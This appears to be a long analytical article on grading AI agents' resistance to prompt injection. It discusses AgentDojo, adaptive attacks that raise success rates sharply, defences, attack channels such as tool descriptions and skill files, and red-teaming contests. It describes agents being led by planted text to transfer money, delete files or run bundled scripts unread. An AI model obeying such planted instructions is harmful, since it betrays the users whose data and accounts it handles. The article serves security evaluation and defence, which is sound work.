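The 83% of defences that Help Net Security's article says "lack independent verification" may still exist. Neelou told the site that independent verification means evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents, so the phrase doesn't mean that someone tried to verify the defences and couldn't. A vendor might have an excellent sandbox and never have published anything about it. Even where public evidence exists, it can include documented compliance, and a compliance certificate may show little about how an agent behaves under attack.

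The 83% is a bigger problem for AIRQ's own ratings, because those unverified defences received credit. An agent may be a Fortified Leader partly because its vendor says it has certain controls, or because AIRQ's assessors expected such a vendor to have them. Neelou says the scheme rewards transparency, so verified defences may count for more. Even so, many agents' positions on the chart must depend on claims that outsiders can't check. Publishing the 17% is to AIRQ's credit, because few graders disclose how much of their evidence is weak.

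Low ratings for defences are uncertain too. Agents that operate a computer's screen scored an average of zero for protections on their output, such as blocking attempts to send data out. This could mean that none of them has these protections, or that their vendors haven't described any.

AIRQ's ratings of attack surface depend partly on published flaws, and researchers publish more flaws in the agents they study most. A popular agent that dozens of teams have examined may therefore look worse than an obscure one that nobody has examined. Neelou and colleagues recognise this and advise buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that an agent is unexamined rather than safe. The advice is good, but a buyer comparing two scores has no simple way to apply it.

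Some of AIRQ's findings come from comparing its own ratings with each other. AIRQ reports that whether an agent can run tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, and that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. AIRQ calculates both blast radius and remaining risk itself. If its rules give more damage points to agents that run tools, a strong link between tool use and blast radius is partly built in. Sandboxing very probably reduces harm, but the 2.6 is a ratio of scores, not of incidents or successful attacks. Measuring the real effect would require attacking the same agents with and without a sandbox.

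The report is more convincing about what a reader can check from an agent's design. It found that 98 of the 100 agents combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send something out. An attacker who hijacks such an agent can use it to steal data. The report also found that 37% of agents have good logging but weak protection, and that 38% can finish an irreversible action before any monitoring could plausibly react. For those agents, a log would help the owner reconstruct a theft but not stop it. Most owners would probably prefer the C-graded agent in the invented scheme, which has weak logging but good protection.

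Neelou and colleagues also recommend scoring every agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has set it up. The two scores for a single product can differ by more than the average scores for different types of agent do. Many vendors leave protections switched off or charge extra for them, so a company that chose an agent for its good score might install it without the settings that earned the score.

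Help Net Security calls the authors independent researchers, but the report is on the website of Adversa AI, a company that Polyakov co-founded and that sells security testing for AI systems. The report recommends that buyers require documented and tested sandboxing and repeat their audits every quarter. Both precautions are reasonable, but they would also create more work for companies like Adversa.

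## Attackers who adapt to the defence

RiskRubric's scanners attack the systems they grade, so a buyer learns more from them than from a review of code or of a vendor's documents. But the results depend on what the scanner does when an attack fails. A fixed attack suite moves on to the next attack, while a real attacker can change the wording and try again. Several experiments have measured how much difference this makes.

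### AgentDojo's four workplaces

Many of the experiments use AgentDojo, which has four settings: a bank, a travel agency, a workspace on the messaging service Slack, and an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. Pairing each of the office's 40 user tasks with each of its six attacker goals gives 240 of the 629 cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account.

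The hostile text arrives in tool output. The attack counts as a success if the agent transfers the money, even if it also calls the text suspicious.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that small changes in an attack's wording greatly affected its success rate. Their standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Picking the best of four wordings for each case added about ten percentage points, while a version that got the user's name wrong succeeded half as often as one that left the name out. They warned against using AgentDojo as a fixed list, because it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against others.

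Much of the field used the test as a fixed list of attacks anyway. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks had stopped working on the leading new models by the middle of 2025. If every new model scores close to zero, the test no longer helps a buyer choose between them.

### From 11% to 81% on one model

In January 2025, the US body now called CAISI published an experiment on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known attacks much better than the previous one, so a grader running those attacks would have given it a higher grade.

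CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside. This matters because an attack tuned to one task may work only on that task. On the tasks set aside, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

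The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had developed them only for the office. An attacker may therefore need to know little about a victim's tools or tasks. The 81% rate doesn't apply to today's agents, but the experiment shows how wrong a low rate can be when it comes from attacks written for earlier models.

### How repeated attempts change the rate

When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times, the average success rate over five goals rose from 57% to only 80%. The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives almost 100% if the goals are equally easy, but a mix of easy and hard goals would explain the gap. For example, if attacks succeed about 71% of the time on four of the goals and never on the fifth, the average for a single attempt is 57%. After 25 attempts, the success rate is practically 100% on the first four goals and still zero on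 the fifth, so the average is 80%. CAISI's real rates probably didn't divide so neatly, but CAISI describes a low success rate for stealing large amounts of data and a high one for running a malicious program.

Other patterns would give the same two averages. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which deals with harmful requests to chatbots, uses a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, to describe how the chance of success varies between requests. A U-shaped curve with parameters of about 0.23 and 0.17, which makes most cases either very easy or very hard, also gives 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. After 100 attempts, however, it gives about 86%, whereas the example with one impossible goal stays at 80%. Someone who knows only the two averages can't tell how much further a persistent attacker would get,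 though the rates for each goal would help.

The formula also assumes that each attempt is an independent chance to succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are informative only if they differ. If the attack text stays the same and the model always responds the same way, 25 attempts are no better than one. The paper recommends checking how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

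Adaptive attacks break the assumption in the other direction, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns. An attacker who learns from failures may have a better chance on each new attempt. If *p*₁ is the chance on the first attempt, given that no earlier one has worked, *p*₂ the chance on the second, and so on, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the chance rises by one percentage point after each failure. Over ten attempts, the attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10% if the chance had stayed at 1%.

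Chouldechova and colleagues add that counting a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds changes what the rate measures. Both of CAISI's averages are correct, but it would be a mistake to compare one agent's rate for a single attempt with another's rate for 25 attempts.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

CAISI tested a model without added defences. By October 2025, researchers had published many defences with reported attack success rates close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them. Some add reminders or markers to the text the model reads, and others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group uses a separate program to filter out suspicious text, and the rest use a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

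The team had four ways of attacking:

- **Gradients:** a program uses the model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a second model trains on its own successes and failures as an attacker.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites the most promising failed attempts.
- **People:** more than 500 contestants write attacks by hand.

For each defence, the team used the attack methods it expected to work best. Against most of the twelve defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the team's search for attacks that would work reached 96%. Not all of the results concern agents. Two of the defences, for instance, are meant to stop users from getting harmful content out of a chatbot.

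The results on 80 AgentDojo cases show most clearly what a fixed attack can miss. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each case. Of the defences in the table, Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and PIGuard is a filter. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
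|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, either with no added defence or with any of the seven defences the team tried. A grader using only that attack would have given all eight versions the same perfect score. But the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the version.

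These results may not reliably rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues say that their figures are not necessarily comparable, because they followed each original paper's test and chose attackers to suit the defence. The search results also vary a lot from run to run, so a defence's lower rate may be due to chance rather than strength. Chance may explain the two-point difference between Spotlighting and PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini.

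The study also does not show that every defence fails, because the team left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen cases, the attack could not have worked against these systems because the planted text arrives too late to change the plan. Such systems suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

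### The gap in 2026

All of those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar gap. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected hostile instructions that a browser agent had encountered on real websites and replayed them to seven agents in a sandbox. The unchanged attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. A program then revised each failed attack based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

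Part of that rise may come from the extra attempts rather than from better attacks. If every task had a 4% chance of success per attempt, 64 independent repeats of the same text would succeed at least once on 93% of tasks. The chance varies between tasks, so repetition alone would probably produce a smaller rise, as CAISI's figures suggest. Replaying the unchanged text 64 times would show how much of the rise came from the revisions.

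Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested newer models, including their own company's, in November 2026. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a user's request and the last tool output contains planted text. The attacker wants the agent to make one particular tool call unrelated to the request. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session might be made to record someone's blood pressure. A team of AI agents searched for text that would work, sharing notes and their best attempts. An attack counted as a success only if practically every detail of the call was correct.

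The most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attacks in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries, but in only 66% when they had their full budget. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted much less often. More capable attacking models did better against every target, so an agent's measured resistance can fall without any change to the agent.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safeguards around the model and chose mostly harmless goals for the attacks, so these results don't mean that a third of attacks on a Gemini product would cause harm. A model that records an unrequested blood pressure reading might still refuse to send a password to an attacker. They chose harmless goals to test whether the model ignores planted instructions in general, rather than only those it recognises as dangerous. They also argue that an attacker could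 combine several harmless steps to cause harm.

Another comparison needs more caution. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, with several defences. The most successful fixed attack on each version succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Some of the twenty-point gap could therefore come from the choice of cases.

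### Defences that held, and against what

He and colleagues also built a defence called RETA, which trains a model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. On two small models, RETA kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, a much better result than most defences have achieved against attackers who adapt.

The evidence for RETA is still limited. The worst result on Qwen3-4B was 7.5%, or three successful attacks in 40 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The attackers may also have been weak. Against the undefended model, the six adaptive attacks succeeded only 32% of the time on average, even though the team had picked cases in which the model was vulnerable, while the fixed attacks averaged 33% on the full set. RETA's average of 2.9% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and it may not hold against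 an attacker like Google DeepMind's.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report an even better result for a much simpler defence. They hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and let an adaptive attacker try to extract them. Five defences that relied on a model to spot or resist attacks all failed. A filter written in ordinary program code blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with the other defences.

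Part of that result follows from how the team counted leaks. The filter looked for exact pieces of the hidden text, and the scoring program also looked for exact matches, so a reply that gave away a secret in altered form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The attacks came from the user's side of the conversation, and the filter checked replies rather than actions such as sending money. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

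Fixed rules still have an advantage, because an attacker can't get an exception through persuasion, much as a client can't make a web server use a cipher that its owner has disabled. But a rule protects only what it covers, and someone has to write it.

Progent, another defence that works outside the model, also survived an adaptive test. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one only 2.6%. That gap is a warning sign about the test, since a real attacker would use whichever attack worked better. The paper acknowledges that one weak attack on one weak model can't establish that Progent is robust.

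*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks, sometimes produces the same odd pattern. It suggests scoring each target by the attack that works best against it. Even then, a low success rate shows only that this attacker failed in the attempts it was allowed, and one with more attempts might succeed.

### Are such attackers realistic?

Few real attackers get hundreds of attempts at the same victim. Someone who hides instructions in an email may never learn how the agent reacted, and certainly won't see a filter's confidence score, which Nasr and colleagues gave their search program. A company could reasonably ask why it should worry about an attacker with these advantages.

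Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much it costs to break. Cryptographers similarly assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a day on rented computers is enough to defeat it. This is a good standard for a paper that claims to have solved prompt injection, but a company deciding whether to install an agent also needs to know the cost, because a thief won't spend $10,000 to steal $100.

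When Nasr and colleagues attacked models and defences with their search, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude cases in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort for an average case. Even so, an amateur with a subscription could make 110 attempts.

If an agent is on sale, an attacker can also buy a copy, practise on it in private and send the victim only the finished text. CAISI's test on unseen tasks resembles this situation, and the attacks still worked. The attacker doesn't always need to know how the defence works. The search defeated MELON in 76% of cases on one model without details of the defence, and in 95% with them.

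The objection is stronger when the attacker can't practise elsewhere. A company's private agent may have its own tools and instructions, and the company can limit attempts or watch for repeated failures. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, one defence lasted 247 rounds of ten attacks each. An attacker who sent nearly 2,500 hostile messages to one company's chatbot would risk being noticed.

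That experiment also shows why a short test can mislead. After 25 rounds, each of the five defences that relied on a model had leaked a little, but none had leaked all the secrets. Each then leaked little or nothing for a long period before failing suddenly, the earliest at round 39 and the last at round 277.

Testers can report the attack success rate at several budgets, rather than only for a single attempt or an unlimited attacker. Kurakin and colleagues did this for Gemini 4 Argon, reporting 13% at 150 queries and 34% at the full budget. A company that can stop an attacker after a few failures may care most about the rate at small budgets, but if anybody can buy its agent and practise on it, the company should look at the rate at large ones.

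### RAISED and the search that found nothing

A failed search for attacks is hard to interpret even when its budget is large. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RAISED*, which presents a new way to train models to resist prompt injection. They record how a model handles a task without an attack, then train a copy to behave the same way when the tool output contains planted text. Some training tasks require the agent to follow legitimate directions from a tool, such as entering a code from an email, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore tools altogether.

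The method cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Google's Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model still completed 83.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5% before, so the improvement didn't come from refusing tasks. Under attack, it completed 80.5% of users' tasks, up from 64%.

Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker called PISmith, which learns by trial and error. For most combinations of model and defence, it never received any reward, so it had no signal showing which attempts were better and couldn't improve. The researchers left these runs out of their results rather than report an adaptive success rate of 0%, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

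The decision was right because a zero could mean either that the model resists every attack of this kind or that the search started too far from any attack that works. One way to tell which is to run the same search on an undefended model known to be vulnerable. If it fails there too, the problem is probably the search. If it succeeds, its failure on the defended model is stronger evidence of resistance, though a better attacker might still get through.

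Dhouib and colleagues therefore limit their claim to fixed attacks and call robustness to adaptive ones an open question. A grader who ran only AgentDojo's fixed attacks would see 1.0% and could give the trained model an A. An assessment that matched the paper's claim would need two entries, 1.0% for fixed attacks and "unknown" for adaptive ones.

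## The same attack through a different channel

An attacker whose planted text fails can rewrite it, as the adaptive attackers in the experiments above did, or put the same text somewhere else. Most of those experiments planted text only in material an agent reads while it works, such as tool output or a web page. Agents also read tool descriptions, skill files and memory, and an agent that resists hostile text in one of these places may obey it in another.

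### Identical text in two places

Sakib and colleagues tested this on thirteen models from six providers. They used AgentDojo's four settings and gave each agent a tool that the attacker controlled. They put the hostile text at the end of the tool's output in one version of the test and at the end of its description in the other. The hostile text, the user's task, the attacker's goal and the program that judged success were identical in both versions.

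The one remaining difference between the two versions is that an agent reads every tool description before it starts but sees a tool's output only if it calls the tool. An agent that never called the tool would count as having resisted. The experiment therefore measures how exposed an agent is through each channel, which is mostly what a buyer needs to know but isn't quite the same as how readily the agent obeys text it has read.

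On average, 37.5% of attacks succeeded through tool outputs and 31.5% through tool descriptions, so neither channel was much more dangerous. But some models ranked very differently on the two channels. Of the thirteen models, Gemini-3-Flash had the second-lowest attack success rate through outputs and the highest through descriptions. GPT-4.1 had the second-highest rate through outputs and the third-lowest through descriptions.

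Among the 78 possible pairs of the thirteen models, 35 (44.9%) reversed order: the model that was safer against attacks through outputs was less safe against attacks through descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so the ranking based on outputs was almost no guide to the ranking based on descriptions. Reversals ranged from 38.5% of pairs in the travel setting to 57.7% in the office setting.

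The count of reversals somewhat overstates the disagreement because it includes near-ties. Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B had nearly equal rates through outputs, 32.1% and 32.3%, but they count as a reversal because Llama did far better through descriptions. Also, 19 of the 35 reversals involve Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-4.1. Among the other eleven models, 16 of 55 pairs (29%) changed order, which is still a high error rate for someone using the ranking to choose a model.

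Testing GPT-5.4 with another 4,000 attacks through tool outputs would not have revealed its vulnerability to the same text in descriptions. None of the 403 attacks through outputs succeeded. If the true success rate had been even 1%, there would have been less than a 2% chance of seeing no successes, so the result is good evidence about that channel and that text. Through descriptions, the same text succeeded 29.4% of the time.

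### How much a test of one channel misses

Sakib and colleagues describe the gap with the worst-channel rate and the underestimation error. With two channels, the worst-channel rate is

worst-channel rate = max(rate through outputs, rate through descriptions)

The underestimation error is the amount by which a test of outputs alone falls short of it:

underestimation error = worst-channel rate − rate through outputs

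They calculate both in each of the four settings and average the results. The error is 65.8 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and zero for GPT-4.1, whose worse channel was already outputs.

The mean error across the thirteen models was 9.1 points, but the median was 1.4, and five models had no error. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the mean falls to 2.1. So the usual test through tool outputs was roughly accurate for most of these models.

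The two models with the largest errors were also the only two with attack success rates below 10% through tool outputs, so a buyer who used that test to find the safest model would have chosen one of them. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because most benchmarks plant text in tool outputs. A developer who trains a model to do well on those benchmarks may improve its resistance there and nowhere else.

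The error also depends on which channel the tester chooses. Testing only through descriptions would have underestimated the worst-channel rate by 15 points on average, more than testing only through outputs.

Finding a model's weaker channel doesn't take much work. When Sakib and colleagues used a model's results in three settings to predict its weaker channel in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time, although with so few models the true figure could be as low as 60%. Trying five cases through both channels recovered about 73% of the risk that an outputs-only test missed. Choosing the channel based on results from other model families did worse than always testing outputs.

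### Two models, four verdicts

A letter grade can turn these differences into opposite recommendations. Suppose a grader gives an A for an attack success rate of up to 10%, a B up to 25%, a C up to 40%, a D up to 60% and an F above that. The cut-offs are invented, but the rates for the two channels come from the experiment.

| Basis of the grade | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-4.1 | Better grade |
|---|---|---|---|
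| Tool outputs only | 8.8%: A | 54.9%: D | Gemini-3-Flash |
| Tool descriptions only | 74.6%: F | 6.8%: A | GPT-4.1 |
| Mean of the two channels | 41.7%: D | 30.9%: C | GPT-4.1 |
| Worst channel | 74.6%: F | 54.9%: D | GPT-4.1 |

Each model could advertise an A from a properly conducted test. Using the mean prevents this, but Gemini-3-Flash's mean of 41.7% is far above the success rate of attacks through outputs and far below that of attacks through descriptions.

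The mean also depends on the share of cases the grader runs through each channel. If outputs make up more than about 60% of the cases, Gemini-3-Flash has the lower average. At 80%, it averages 22.0%, a B, while GPT-4.1 averages 45.3%, a D. The grader could choose that mix simply because more test cases exist for outputs.

The worst-channel rate doesn't depend on the mix, but it can still be the wrong number for a particular buyer. A company that writes all its own tools and their descriptions faces little risk from tool descriptions written by outsiders, and on these figures it could sensibly prefer Gemini-3-Flash despite the F. It would need the rate for each channel to see that.

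Newer models have replaced both, so the table is an example of how grading works, not a buying guide. The November tests of Gemini 4 Argon put the hostile text in tool outputs, so they can't show whether the model also resists hostile text in tool descriptions.

### Defences that cover one channel

Tests of defences have the same weakness. Sakib and colleagues tried three of AgentDojo's defences on three models in the banking setting.

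| Defence | Success through outputs | Success through descriptions | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering the tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request cut attacks through tool outputs by about two-fifths but didn't reduce attacks through tool descriptions. A vendor who tested only outputs could truthfully report the improvement. Spotlighting made little difference in either channel. Both defences work on text that arrives during a task, after the agent has read the tool descriptions.

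The filter stopped every attack by withholding tools from the agent, so it would get the best possible grade if judged on security alone. But the agent needed some of those tools, and it completed barely a quarter of its ordinary tasks.

An older study found a similar gap in website chatbots, where stricter instructions blocked one attack but did not protect the chatbot's tools. In *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues examined 17 plugins that let websites add a chatbot, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a simulated shop. They compared a lax system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) with two stricter ones. When an attacker typed a message asking the chatbot to write computer code, the attack succeeded 10% of the time under the lax prompt and never under the stricter ones. When the message tried to make the chatbot misuse its notification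 tool, the attack succeeded 37% of the time under the lax prompt and 38% and 37% under the stricter ones.

These attacks tried to override the tool's instructions rather than arriving through them, so they don't test hostile tool descriptions. They do show that a stricter system prompt can leave the tools exposed. Rewriting the tool instructions to resist such attacks worked better and cut their success by 40% to 75%.

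Kaya and colleagues also found that the risk from a piece of text depends on where the developer's software puts it. They planted an instruction in a product-page comment that the chatbot later retrieved to answer a customer. With the lax prompt, the attack succeeded in 13% of runs when the software labelled the retrieved text as tool output, and in 41% when it pasted the text into the system prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were one run in ten and nine in ten. Models give tool output less authority than the system prompt, so a plugin that pastes web text into the system prompt loses that protection. Two shops using the same model could therefore face very different risks from the same hostile comment.

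### Skill files

Defences such as Spotlighting label outside text as data and discourage the model from following instructions in it. Labels can't solve the problem of harmful skill files, because a skill file consists of instructions that the user installed for the agent to follow. The agent has to work out which of those instructions are harmful.

Whether an instruction in a skill file is malicious can depend on facts outside the file. An instruction to copy every finished document to a backup server is sensible if the company owns the server, but it is theft if an attacker does. Systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text are also a poor fit for skills, which are supposed to change how the agent does the job.

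*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from 2025 by placing hostile instructions in 23 skills. Some instructions were harmful in any context, such as deleting all of a user's files. In single runs, the agents carried out these instructions at rates from 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini).

An instruction's position mattered even within one file. The researchers tried each instruction at five different lines and counted it as successful if any version worked. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 66.7% of the instructions, compared with 46.3% in single runs, while Haiku's rate barely moved. The size of the rise is uncertain because five tries would raise most rates somewhat even if position made no difference, and the two figures come from different sets of attacks and different judges.

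Moving the harmful part into a separate script bundled with the skill also helped the attacker. For instructions that were harmful only in some contexts, the attack success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8%, partly because agents often ran the script without reading it. A reviewer who checked only the main skill file would also miss the harmful part.

The skill's short description is another channel. On three models that had been warned about the harmful action, adding a sentence to the description raised the attack's success rate from 26.1% to 43.7%. The attacker also kept the instruction in the main file, so some of the increase may come from having two hostile passages instead of one. This makes the channel's effect harder to isolate than in the comparison by Sakib and colleagues.

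### INFUSE: twelve channels and a cost limit

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a broader benchmark, gave agents 40 command-line jobs, such as fixing bugs and organising files, and planted text from 56 attacks. Its software records twelve kinds of material that an agent reads, including files, settings, logs, error messages and the output of the agent's own commands.

Across 19 models, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, as judged by a language model. The results are broken down by model, job and type of harm, but not by channel, so they can't be used to calculate a worst-channel rate. The twelve channels also don't include tool descriptions supplied by a hostile outsider, because the agents' only tool was the command line. An agent could do well on INFUSE and still have the weakness that Sakib and colleagues found in GPT-5.4.

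Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, and would top any ranking based on that column. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as robustness because their spending limit, typically $1.50 per run, cut the model's runs short. If the money runs out before an agent reaches the planted text or can act on it, the attack fails even if the model would not have resisted it.

On a second measure, however, six other models did better than Sonnet 4.6. A program searched for traces of a successful attack, such as altered files, and found them in 11.4% of Sonnet 4.6's runs. That figure may be too high, because the program sometimes mistakes an innocent command for an attack. It may also be too low, because the same spending limit cut some runs short. The obvious way to settle this would be to repeat those runs with a higher limit.

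INFUSE also shows how much a stricter prompt can help. On a selection of jobs where agents were especially vulnerable, the attacks' success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3% when the prompt told the agent to follow only the user's request and repeated this after everything the agent read. Repeating the user's request worked much less well against hostile tool descriptions. The INFUSE attacks all arrived in material that the agent read during its work, where such reminders should help most.

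The program around the model also affected whether attacks worked. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test program and replayed them on the same models inside the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% worked again. Some might also have failed on a second try in the original program, but the drop is large enough that a success rate measured in one program shouldn't be assumed to hold for the same model in another.

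Testers can broaden a test by adding more kinds of attack as well as more channels. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compares nine prompt injection benchmarks by the properties of their attacks, such as whether an attack concerns the user's own task or waits for a condition before taking effect. One benchmark has more than 208,000 attack texts but only four scenarios. Across all nine, 13% of the possible pairings of attack properties never appear.

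They then rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases so that each attack was conditional and tried to alter the content of the user's own task. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, resisted all 40 original cases but fell for 17.5% of the rewritten ones, which used the same channel. A worst-channel rate measured with one kind of attack could therefore be far too low for another kind, even if the tester covered every channel.

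### When the channel makes little difference

Not every experiment finds a large effect. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) planted text in a simulated kitchen robot's task instruction and in its observations, where the text appeared as if the robot had read it on a wall notice. They tried five styles of persuasion and measured the share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed.

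When the attacker wanted the robot to break a mug and an egg, it usually mattered little whether the text arrived through observations or the task instruction. When the text imitated a system override, the robot completed 50% of the steps through either channel. With two other styles, it completed 70% through observations and 60% through the instruction. For a fourth style, which told the robot to put things somewhere else, the rates differed by 20 points. With a command that had no persuasive wording, the robot completed 20% through observations and 50% through the instruction, so persuasive wording seems to have made up for observations being the less trusted channel.

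That result didn't hold for a harder goal. When the attacker wanted the robot to complete four steps in order, ending with a knife inside a closed microwave, the three styles tested got an average of 15% of the steps done through observations and 45% through the task instruction. One style fell to 5% through observations but stayed at 60% through the instruction. This is probably because the part of the system that makes plans reads the task instruction but not the observations, so an attack on the instruction could get all four steps into the plan.

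The experiment used one old model, GPT-4o-mini, with five runs per combination, so a difference of ten points could easily be chance. It is reasonable evidence that channels don't always matter, but weak evidence about how often they do.

Sakib and colleagues' main experiment was limited to two channels and one basic attack text. They repeated the comparison in a small test outside AgentDojo, with four scenarios and five runs of each. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 each remained more vulnerable through the same channel as before. Llama-3.3-70B had been much more vulnerable through outputs in AgentDojo, but in this test the attack succeeded 75% of the time through descriptions and 25% through outputs. Which channel leaves a model more vulnerable may therefore depend on the tools and tasks around it. Removing any one of four parts of the attack text raised success through descriptions from 42.2%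 to between 46.7% and 58.3%, so the text wasn't the strongest available and an adaptive attacker would probably have done better.

### Why an attacker doesn't face the average

An average over channels gives the success rate of an attacker who picks a channel at random, in the same proportions as the tester. Against Gemini-3-Flash, an attacker who chose outputs or descriptions with equal probability would succeed 41.7% of the time. An attacker who knew the model's weakness would always use descriptions and succeed 74.6% of the time. A handful of trials on a purchased copy would probably be enough to find that weakness. If the developer then made the output channel completely safe, the average would fall to 37.3%, but this attacker would still succeed 74.6% of the time.

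An attacker may also use several channels at once. If the two chances were independent, planting the text in both places would succeed against Gemini-3-Flash

1 − (1 − 0.088)(1 − 0.746) = 76.8%

of the time. The worst-channel rate can therefore be lower than the risk from an attacker who can reach every tested channel. An untested channel could raise the risk further.

Text can also move from one channel to another. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an instruction in an ordinary document led the assistant to store a rule in its memory. The rule then affected later conversations unrelated to the document. A test that ended with the first conversation would have recorded a correct summary and no visible harm.

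Attackers can't always choose their channel, however. Anyone can send an email, but to plant text in a tool description, an attacker has to get the victim to install a hostile tool or take over one the victim already uses. Attacks that succeed 9% of the time through email could do more damage than attacks that succeed 75% of the time through tool descriptions if thousands of strangers can send emails and almost nobody can change a description. The fairest comparison uses the highest success rate among the channels that a particular attacker, such as a stranger or a tool supplier, can reach.

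Picking the highest measured rate also biases the result upward. Suppose attacks on an agent truly succeed 10% of the time through each of twelve channels, and a tester runs 20 attacks through each. Some channels will look worse than others by luck, and the highest measured rate will average about 22%. A grader who wants to publish a worst-channel rate should run a fresh set of attacks through the channel that came out worst and report that result.

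## Red-teaming competitions and developers' system cards

In most of the experiments so far, a few researchers or a program wrote the attacks. A competition can draw on hundreds of people with different tricks and a reason to keep trying. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs contests where members of the public win prizes for attacking AI models. Security workers call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

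Developers use attacks from these contests, along with their own tests, to produce figures for their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's tests and risks when they release it.

### 464 people against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of one contest. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them.

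The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. In each, the attacker's text was somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of their urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out.

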